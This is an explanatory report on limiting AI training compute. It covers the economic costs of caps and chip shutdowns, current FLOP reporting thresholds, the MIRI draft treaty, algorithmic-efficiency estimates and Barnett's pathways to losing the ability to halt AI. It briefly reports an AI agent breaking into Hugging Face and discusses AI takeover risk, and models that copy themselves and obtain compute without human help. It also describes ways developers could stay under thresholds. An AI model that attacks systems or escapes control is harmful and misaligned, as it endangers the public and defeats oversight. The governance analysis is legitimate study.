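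Switching chips off would end the services that run on them. Anthropic alone would lose about $68 billion a year in revenue, at its third-quarter rate, and its customers would lose tools they have built into their work. An order covering all AI chips would also stop the scientific software and recommendation systems that account for much of the chips' use worldwide. The chips' market value would collapse if nobody could legally run them, but the buildings and power connections would keep some of their value.

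Strategic value is the hardest kind to express in money because it depends on what rivals have. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. A training cap that bound only American developers would use up that lead, while one that also bound China would weaken the United States' position much less. Neither cap would stop an army from using the models it already has, but switching off chips would, unless governments exempted their own chips.

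### Why a training cap could lower asset prices

Investors are paying today for models that nobody has trained yet. Anthropic sold its shares in November at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The price closed 17% higher on the first day of trading, as Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports. Yet Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. (The much larger net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports, came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.)

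A rough calculation suggests that much of Anthropic's offer price depends on future models. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 66% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. At the third-quarter rate, that would be about $45 billion a year. The valuation at the offer price is about 25 times what the company would keep each year if it stopped all research, before paying its remaining staff and taxes. Few buyers expect the current Claude models to sell for 25 years. A training cap could forbid the company's core business plan, which the blogger thezvi describes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* as having AI improve AI. The blogger adds that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

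A developer would lose less from a cap that also applied to its rivals than from a cap on it alone. If no rival could release a better model, each developer could sell its existing models for longer and save the billions it now spends on research. Profits might rise at first, but slower developers could eventually reach the cap too, and competition would then push prices down towards the cost of running the models.

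Anthropic has also promised to pay for compute on the assumption that it will grow. The Tech Portal puts its purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this. Anthropic can cancel its deal with SpaceXAI at 90 days' notice from early 2027, but its contracts with Google and Amazon require minimum payments however little compute it uses. Tom's Hardware's list of ways to exit the contracts does not include a change in the law.

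Google, Amazon and others already expect those payments as income. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has made purchase commitments of its own worth $924 billion, 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* reports. Amazon and Google also each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offer price. A training cap that hurt Anthropic would therefore reduce both the value of those shares and the two companies' expected sales.

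Markets already react strongly to news much smaller than a cap on compute. In October Microsoft reported that it had spent less than planned because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, and shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two companies that rent out AI chips, each fell about 5% in after-hours trading. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter reports, according to Finance.ua, without any new restriction on compute. If share prices fell after a cap, the cap may not be responsible for the whole fall, because part of the value would disappear anyway if investors are too optimistic about AI.

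### Where the losses would fall

An order to switch off chips would hurt their owners most, while a ban on installing new ones would fall hardest on chipmakers. The United States has the most at stake overall, since American companies own the leading models and, as of late 2025, at least 71% of the world's AI compute. Some of their data centres are abroad, so the share inside the country is lower. The International Energy Agency estimated that the United States used 45% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024 and China 25%, counting all computing, not just AI.

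China's specialist AI developers have less money at risk than America's. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI, though neither is as large as China's biggest technology companies. China would also give up the chance to build its own frontier industry, including advanced chip and memory production. The effect on China of an American cap is harder to predict. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If American progress slowed, they would have less to learn from, and they would not necessarily gain the revenue that American companies lost.

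A freeze on construction would quickly hurt Taiwan and South Korea, because TSMC (about 75% of the foundry market) and the memory makers SK hynix and Samsung (together about 83% of high-bandwidth memory revenue) earn their money from new equipment. 聯合新聞網 notes that the Taiwanese companies Hon Hai, Quanta and Wistron also benefit from the cloud companies' orders. The memory makers could move some production back to ordinary memory, and TSMC could make more chips for phones and computers, but probably at lower prices. A training cap could also hurt these companies, since developers who can do less research may order fewer chips.

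The Netherlands depends on a single company, ASML. Its customers use its EUV machines to make phone chips as well as AI chips, so ASML's monopoly makes the country look more exposed to AI than it is. Even so, chipmakers that postponed expansion would also postpone buying machines. Britain has a smaller stake through Nscale, a cloud company with a contract from Anthropic worth up to $44.6 billion.

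Gulf states have invested in AI developers through their sovereign funds and plan large data centres, including a five-gigawatt campus that Abu Dhabi announced in 2025. No reliable figure exists for their share of world AI investment. A freeze would harm them greatly relative to what they have now, because much of their expected gain depends on sites they have not finished.

Most other countries mainly buy AI services and own few of the assets that would lose value, which matters for any scheme to compensate the losers. A training cap would do them little harm at first, but they would miss out on improvements that better models might have brought to their hospitals and businesses. A freeze would expose them to higher prices, and a shutdown would take away services for which many have no domestic replacement.

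### Harms avoided

Supporters of restrictions argue that this account is one-sided if it counts lost profits but leaves out the catastrophe a restriction might prevent. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) puts the risk of an AI takeover, which need not mean extinction, at perhaps as high as 50% if people do not take significant additional precautions. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency, so he knows the technology well, but his estimate is a personal judgement.

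Even on the lower estimate, a restriction that works would be worth very large economic costs. Suppose it costs $1 trillion a year for ten years, and each of the world's roughly 8 billion lives is valued at $1 million, much less than the figure American regulators use. Extinction would then cost $8,000 trillion. The restriction's benefit would exceed its $10 trillion cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 0.13 percentage points, an eightieth of a 10% risk.

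A fair calculation must also include people whom better AI might have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If better models could have prevented 5% of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 30 million deaths, adding $30 trillion to the cost at the same valuation. The required reduction in risk would then rise to 40/8,000, or 0.5 percentage points. The 5% is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the true figure.

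On these numbers, somebody who puts the total risk at 0.1% would reject the restriction, and nobody can measure whether that person or Christiano is right. Critics can also object that a large enough catastrophe would justify almost any sacrifice, however small its probability. The type of restriction matters as much as the size of the risk. A freeze on construction could impose heavy costs and prevent little if developers kept training larger models at existing sites. A restriction that moved development to secret sites or less careful countries could make a catastrophe more likely.

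## Limits on training compute

A law that sets a training compute threshold in FLOP may require developers to report runs above it, require them to get permission before starting, or prohibit such runs. Reporting thresholds exist in the European Union and some American states, while thresholds for approval or prohibition exist mainly in proposals.

Amounts of training compute are easier to compare as running times. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10^19 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, 10^25 in three days, 10^26 in a month and 10^27 in nine and a half months.

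### Reporting thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act has the lowest of the main thresholds. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that, under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of reasonably foreseeing that it will, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The developer can contest the classification with evidence such as benchmark results, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, revise the threshold or add other indicators.

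Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based method is the one used for the cluster above. The architecture-based method works from the design of the model, and for most language models it comes close to

total FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. For each token, the model does about two operations per weight to make its prediction and four more to work out how the weight should change. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues use a figure of 3 × 10^24.

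Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and mitigate dangers that, according to the European Commission, include loss of control over the model. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission has been able to investigate developers, order corrective measures and impose fines since 2 August 2026. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

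California and New York both set their training-compute threshold at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March and that it gives developers only 72 hours to report most incidents. They must alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

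New York imposes its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes, so publicity and the threat of further legal action probably matter more than the fine. A similar Illinois law also starts in 2027 and adds independent audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

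The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would restore the 10^26 threshold at the federal level. Its original text would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but one of its sponsors is rewriting that clause so that stricter state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Senate negotiators have discussed a draft that would go further by letting the federal government block unsafe models, and that would override state laws (Stan's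 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)).

No law in force caps training compute. A company can legally train a model a thousand times larger than any in existence if it can get the chips. The authorities also depend on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical means of checking a reported FLOP count or detecting an unreported run.

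### Approval and prohibition

An approval threshold lets a regulator intervene before a model exists. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a ControlAI plan separate from the superintelligence bill, proposes one for Britain. A developer would need a licence to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, and its application would have to include procedures for shutting the model down if the risk became unacceptable. The Sanders–Casar bill would apply the same threshold to its pause and its charters.

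*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a system of licensing before training would burden few companies, because only a handful can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year. Governments could make access to the newest chips conditional on taking part. However, the regulator has to judge a model before it is trained. It can examine the developer's plans, security and past conduct, but it cannot test the abilities that are the reason for requiring a licence.

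Prohibition removes that judgement for runs above the limit, so its effect depends on where the limit is set. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that only four give a numerical limit. Miotti's and Aguirre's prohibition thresholds are the highest, each a thousand times the lowest, which Scher and colleagues propose. The threshold proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues is in between.

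| Rule or proposal | Report above (FLOP) | Permission or monitoring above (FLOP) | Prohibition above (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | – | – | in force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | – | – | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | – | – | from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | – | – | bill |
| ControlAI training licence | – | 10^25 | – | proposal |
| Sanders–Casar | – | 10^25, after a pause | – | bill |
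| Miotti | – | 10^25 | 10^27 | proposal |
| Aguirre | – | 10^25 | 10^27 | proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | – | 10^25 | proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | – | 10^22 | 10^24 | proposal |

### The MIRI draft agreement

The last row refers to the MIRI draft agreement, a treaty text that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025 as an example of how the United States and China could lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence. It combines limits on training with controls on chips and AI research, and no government has adopted it.

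Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. Pre-training is the first large run, from which a model learns general patterns, and post-training is any run after that. Further training of a model that already existed when the agreement took effect also counts as post-training. Chips can calculate with numbers of different precision, and less precise arithmetic takes fewer computing resources. The draft counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot reduce its total by changing the number format.

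Article IV lets anyone train below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Sixteen H100 chips running at 8-bit precision would need about a week to reach this level, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance to the coalition's technical body and give that body's staff supervised access to all the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes, which gives each country a veto over medium-sized AI projects in the other.

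The run may use only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through) and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. Post-training above 10^23 FLOP and any training above 10^24 FLOP are prohibited.

The technical body could exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, allowing them to exceed 10^24 FLOP under its supervision. Its director-general could also change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

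### How low the limit is

Many existing models would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 used three times the compute the draft would allow for a new model, DeepSeek-R1 used four times and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B used five times. They counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP that year, and GPT-4 was the first of them.

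Developers rarely publish training compute figures for their leading models, but New York's law provides indirect evidence. It requires OpenAI and Anthropic to register as frontier developers, a category for companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Their largest models have therefore probably used at least a hundred times as much compute as the draft's limit.

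Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training because the weights of many large models are already public and governments cannot get them back. This limit is 2.5% of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 and less than 1% of that used for GPT-4. People could go on using the public models but could not improve them much. Scher and colleagues think preventing large modifications is the most a treaty could do about such models.

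Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting the main limit below the current frontier. Since nobody knows how much training is dangerous, they would rather set the limit too low than too high. The limit also needs a margin for better algorithms that appear before a treaty takes effect. And once somebody has trained an AI that can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control inference too, which requires much more intrusive supervision. They would rather limit what models can do than how they are trained, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

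They also cite earlier treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large ships, which is a precedent for a limit below what countries already have. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. These treaties show that states can agree on numerical limits and even on reductions. But a kiloton measures explosive force directly, whereas critics of the threshold dispute the link between FLOP and danger.

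### What counts as one run

A FLOP limit works only if developers cannot divide the computation into pieces that fall below it. The New York law adds a developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and material modifications to the original training, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains, and the EU's threshold is also cumulative. Articles II and IV of the MIRI draft apply their limits to each run and include no rule for adding up a series of runs. A hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP on the same model would each need no approval, though they total 9 × 10^23. An inspector could argue that a planned series is a single process, but an explicit rule would be safer.

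Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another developer's model generally becomes responsible for the modified version as a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025)). If the company cannot find out how much compute the original used, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, which adds that the guidelines are not binding.

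An allowance of a third is generous. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the extra training that teaches a model to reason at length can need very little compute and still improve its performance significantly. The MIRI draft's fixed limit of 10^23 is much stricter for large models. Instead of setting a compute threshold for modifications, ControlAI's proposal requires a separate licence for applications that modify a licensed model, with automatic approval if its abilities do not increase significantly, which somebody would have to measure.

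Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a model using 100 billion weights generates 10 billion tokens. At two operations per weight per token, this takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Training a 10-billion-weight model on that text takes another 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Together, these steps use about a quarter of the compute at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval, even if the large model took 10^26 FLOP to train.

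Technology's Legal Edge reports that the EU's guidelines still cover smaller variants derived from a larger covered model, which partly addresses distillation. This rule is much harder to enforce against an outsider who trains a model on answers collected from a public chatbot. But a model that only imitates another usually will not surpass it. Distillation is therefore a bigger problem for a government that wants to know who has dangerous models than for a treaty meant to stop anyone from building a more capable one.

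Merging combines the weights of two trained models, for example by averaging them. It takes almost no computation, and plain averaging may not even count as "training" under the MIRI draft, since it optimises nothing. Two models that each took 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train could become one with a combined training total of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Regulators could count the training of every earlier model that a merged model was built from, but they would need reliable records from developers in different countries. A merged model may not be as capable as one trained with the combined total from the start, so this rule would sometimes overstate the risk. Developers can also enlarge a trained model and continue its training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists this among four ways of staying below a threshold, which it takes from the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos.

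Reinforcement learning is the hardest case because much of it is inference. The model has to produce many attempts at a problem before training can strengthen the successful ones. If a developer generates sixteen attempts of equal length and trains the model on only one, generation takes 32 operations per weight for every 6 used in learning, so it accounts for 84% of the total. With that split, a run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP on an existing model is six times the MIRI draft's limit for post-training if generation counts, and just below the limit if it does not.

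The draft's definition covers the whole process of reinforcement learning, which suggests that generating the model's attempts counts as training compute. A developer might respond by generating attempts in one data centre as ordinary inference, storing the successful ones, and fine-tuning the model on them later somewhere else. A workable rule would count all computation done to produce training material, so inspectors would have to establish what each computation was for.

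Even that rule does not cover inference, the computation a finished model uses to produce answers. A model can often give better answers if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24, a hundredth as much, in a model that uses repeated inference. These figures are illustrative, not experimental, but existing thresholds impose no duties on inference.

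*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes an approximate measure that combines the two:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute),

where a and b are weights that somebody has to choose. If they are equal, ten times as much inference makes up for a tenth of the training. The measure would probably track abilities better than training compute alone. However, users decide how much inference to spend on a task after the model is finished, so a regulator could not rely on the score when deciding whether to let training begin.

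### The dispute over compute as a proxy for danger

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use training compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, outsiders can check it at least in principle, and it tends to rise with a model's abilities. Those abilities are a better guide to risk, but nobody can test them before the model exists. Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy and advise against using it alone to decide what precautions a model needs.

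Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. She writes that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that a fixed threshold relies on people being able to predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier.

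Recent models support Hooker on comparisons across time. GPT-4, released in 2023, is above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are below it, although Scher and colleagues describe models of this size as near the frontier in 2025. Going by compute alone, the EU would examine the older model and ignore two newer ones that are probably more capable. California's threshold is at least twenty times the compute used to train either newer model. The European Commission can partly correct such mistakes by designating a model below 10^25 FLOP, but it first has to notice the model.

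The compute used to train notable models has grown tenfold about every 20 months since 2010, so more models exceed a fixed threshold each year. The EU's threshold covered one known model in early 2023 and about 30 by 2025, which is still few enough for a regulator to examine individually.

Compute thresholds have worked well for finding the right companies. They cover OpenAI and Anthropic and exclude nearly all other businesses that use AI. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which Soares treats as a real example of the systemic risk that the EU's law is meant to address. A FLOP count would have directed a regulator to OpenAI beforehand, but the regulator would have needed tests to distinguish those two models from others of the same size that had never attacked anyone.

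Sastry and colleagues list specialised models that use little compute but have dangerous abilities among the limits of compute governance. Biden's executive order set a threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one in an attempt to catch them, but a regulator can add such a threshold only for dangers it has already thought of.

How much these errors matter depends on what the rule requires once a model crosses the threshold. If a reporting rule covers a harmless model, its developer has to write some documents, while a ban would prevent the model from being built. Hooker's criticism therefore weakens the case for a ban much more than the case for a reporting rule, and Heim and Koessler's argument does not by itself support a ban.

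Scher and colleagues accept many needless prohibitions to reduce the chance of a catastrophic mistake, and rely on exemptions to allow some useful projects. Miotti's and Aguirre's limit of 10^27 would prohibit far fewer harmless models but is more likely to allow a dangerous one, and scaling laws cannot be used to determine which limit is right. The band between 10^22 and 10^24 in the MIRI draft works much as Heim and Koessler recommend, since runs are selected for attention by their compute and inspectors then look at the model itself. Scher and colleagues still want an absolute limit above that band because they do not trust any existing method to predict when a larger model will become dangerous.

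## How better algorithms weaken a fixed compute limit

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow more capable models every year as training methods improve. Analysts describe this with effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If developers become ten times more efficient, a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what used to take 10^25, so its effective compute is 10^25. The gain comes from better training data as well as better algorithms.

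Suppose efficiency improves by a factor g each year. The computation needed for a fixed capability then falls by a factor of g^t after t years:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ g^t

If a dangerous capability would require 10^26 FLOP with today's methods and the law prohibits runs above 10^24, the law has a hundredfold margin. If better algorithms divide the compute required by 3 each year, that margin lasts about 4.2 years. It lasts about 2.6 years if the yearly factor is 6, 1.7 years if it is 16 and 1.1 years if it is 60. The 10^26 figure is illustrative, and raising it a hundredfold, to 10^28 FLOP, would only double these periods.

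### Where the estimates come from

All four values of g come from published estimates. The lowest, 3, is from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. That estimate covers only pre-training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

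capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of a developer's methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since each generation used one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of the day, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

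Each generation supplied only four models, and the estimated rate depends heavily on which generation is used. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. With statistical error included, Ho and colleagues put the range at 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress.

The two highest values come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) by Aaron Scher, who worked on the MIRI draft agreement. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher drew a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The median slope was 16× per year, and an average weighted towards the levels he trusted most was about 60×. The slopes for individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×, which a critic in the discussion under the paper took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The critic also blamed two unusually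 wasteful models for the high result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16× and the average fell to 44×. Overall, he expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly later developers can match a capability that somebody has already reached. These developers can train on a larger model's outputs, and they know the goal is achievable. Progress at the frontier, where there is nobody to copy, may be slower. The frontier rate is more relevant to superintelligence but harder to measure.

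The data are poor for every method. Few developers publish their training compute, and some tune their models to do well on tests. Newer models also reason for longer before answering, so some of the apparent saving in training compute is a shift to inference. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho also points out that his own 2024 study assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. Ho's best guess is now about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Growth of 10 times a year would use up the hundredfold margin in two years.

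Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the company's 2019 model GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent now costs $73. The cost has fallen by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year, but this reflects cheaper chips as well as better methods.

### Whether progress needs large experiments

These rates come from a period when training runs were growing rapidly. A compute limit would stop that growth, which might also slow algorithmic progress.

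Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern components from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most components saved less than half of the compute. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, such as better data, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

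Much of the missing gain appeared only at larger scale. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the larger runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. On this account, much of the apparently steady stream of inventions is really a few inventions that bring larger gains as developers use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on scaling, including legal ones, "may substantially slow" algorithmic progress.

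A compute limit could also make useful new ideas harder to recognise. An OpenAI researcher whom Ho quotes says that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale, and that the reverse can happen. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes the Transformer, which is equivalent to having 10 to 50 times as much compute at large scale, from changes that save no training compute.

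However, these results support a 10^24 limit less than they seem to. The 2023 runs in the extrapolation used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a seventieth of that limit, so developers could legally get most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe. Their own experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. They also did not test improvements in data or post-training. Ho thinks better data explains much of recent progress, partly because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. A strict limit would most likely reduce g but leave it well above 1, though nobody has measured how much it would fall.

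### Longer inference and AI researchers

Models that reason for longer before answering have already weakened the link between training compute and ability. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that on some tests the early reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times more pre-training. If algorithms normally become three times more efficient each year, that equals about two years of ordinary progress arriving at once. Scher and colleagues treat OpenAI's o-series, which began this approach, as an early sign that their plan may rely too heavily on the assumption that capable models need a lot of training.

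In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI and is another co-author of the draft agreement, sees one limit on this danger. A model that becomes dangerous only with an enormous amount of inference needs a large cluster, and under the MIRI draft inspectors would already be watching every large cluster. But the inspectors would then have to judge what the model was doing, whereas the draft mainly requires them to establish that nobody is training a new one.

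AI systems that do AI research are a greater threat to a compute limit. Such a system could find better algorithms using only inference, without breaking a limit on training compute, and those algorithms would make the next system a better researcher. Economists describe this feedback with a parameter r, defined so that doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress can accelerate if r is above 1, but slows if r is below 1. Some estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it.

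Epoch AI's Ho thinks many of these estimates are too low, because they assume efficiency only triples each year. But they also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which makes them too high. On balance, Ho leans against an explosive feedback loop, but still gives perhaps a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold within a year. That would reduce the 10^26 FLOP in the example to 10^21, a tenth of the level at which the MIRI draft begins to require permission. Revising the limit once a year would then be much too slow.

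### Why a dangerous model is hard to contain

Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe itself, could substantially help build a model that would, or could be modified to do either. This definition includes a model that is harmless to talk to but good at AI research.

A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. The MIRI draft allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100 chips have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, and Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around 1 terabyte. A dangerous model of that size could therefore run on an unmonitored cluster.

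Deleting the model does not solve the problem, because its owner cannot prove to a rival government that no copy remains. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many more along the way. Even if inspectors kept tamper-proof records of the whole run, somebody could reconstruct the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use, and the developer could do this more easily than an outside thief. Barnett therefore thinks that the existence alone of such a model should lead to monitoring of its developer's inference and continued surveillance against theft, and that even this may come too late.

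Containment becomes harder once the weights are public, and hardest if the model can obtain computing power and copy itself without human help. A RAND Corporation report that Barnett cites considers responses as extreme as shutting down the global internet or detonating weapons at high altitude to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Even these might fail, since some data centres have shielding. Preventing the training run, by contrast, requires control over a few large sites for a few months.

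### Barnett's fifteen pathways

*The Closing Window* examines whether governments that do not want to restrict AI today would still be able to do so later. Barnett lists fifteen ways they could lose that ability. Three involve losing track of hardware, four involve training thresholds becoming ineffective, three involve dangerous models and five involve politics. He also rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

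| Reversibility | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of autonomous models |
| Difficult | existing chips that nobody can track; new chip production that nobody can track; training across separate sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
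| Reversible | subversion of chip monitoring; AI companies' influence; states' refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

Barnett also charts which pathways can cause or worsen others. Eight of them can lead directly to a dangerous model. Failed research restrictions do so indirectly, by allowing better algorithms, new paradigms and training across separate sites. A dangerous model that can do research in turn makes the restrictions even less effective. States' refusal of verification can cause research restrictions to fail, and eight other pathways make refusal more likely or more damaging.

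The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he offers no way to measure how far the world has moved along any pathway. He sees this as a reason to act early, since governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. A sceptic could answer that the same argument would justify acting early at any time, on any technology whose dangers are uncertain. His reply is that his recommendations would impose little burden. To keep a halt possible without imposing one, he recommends tracking chips, keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring developers to report on capabilities, and diplomacy between the United States and China.

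None of Barnett's recommendations would slow algorithmic progress, which is among the five pathways he considers almost impossible to reverse. If progress is close to 10 times a year, a government that followed all of his advice would still see its safety margin shrink about tenfold every year it waited. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research.

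### Lowering the limit over time

The simplest response is to lower the threshold as efficiency improves, which the MIRI draft permits. To keep the same margin, the limit would have to fall by a factor of g each year. If g is 3, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^22 after about four years. A single H100-equivalent at 40% utilisation can do that much computation in under ten months.

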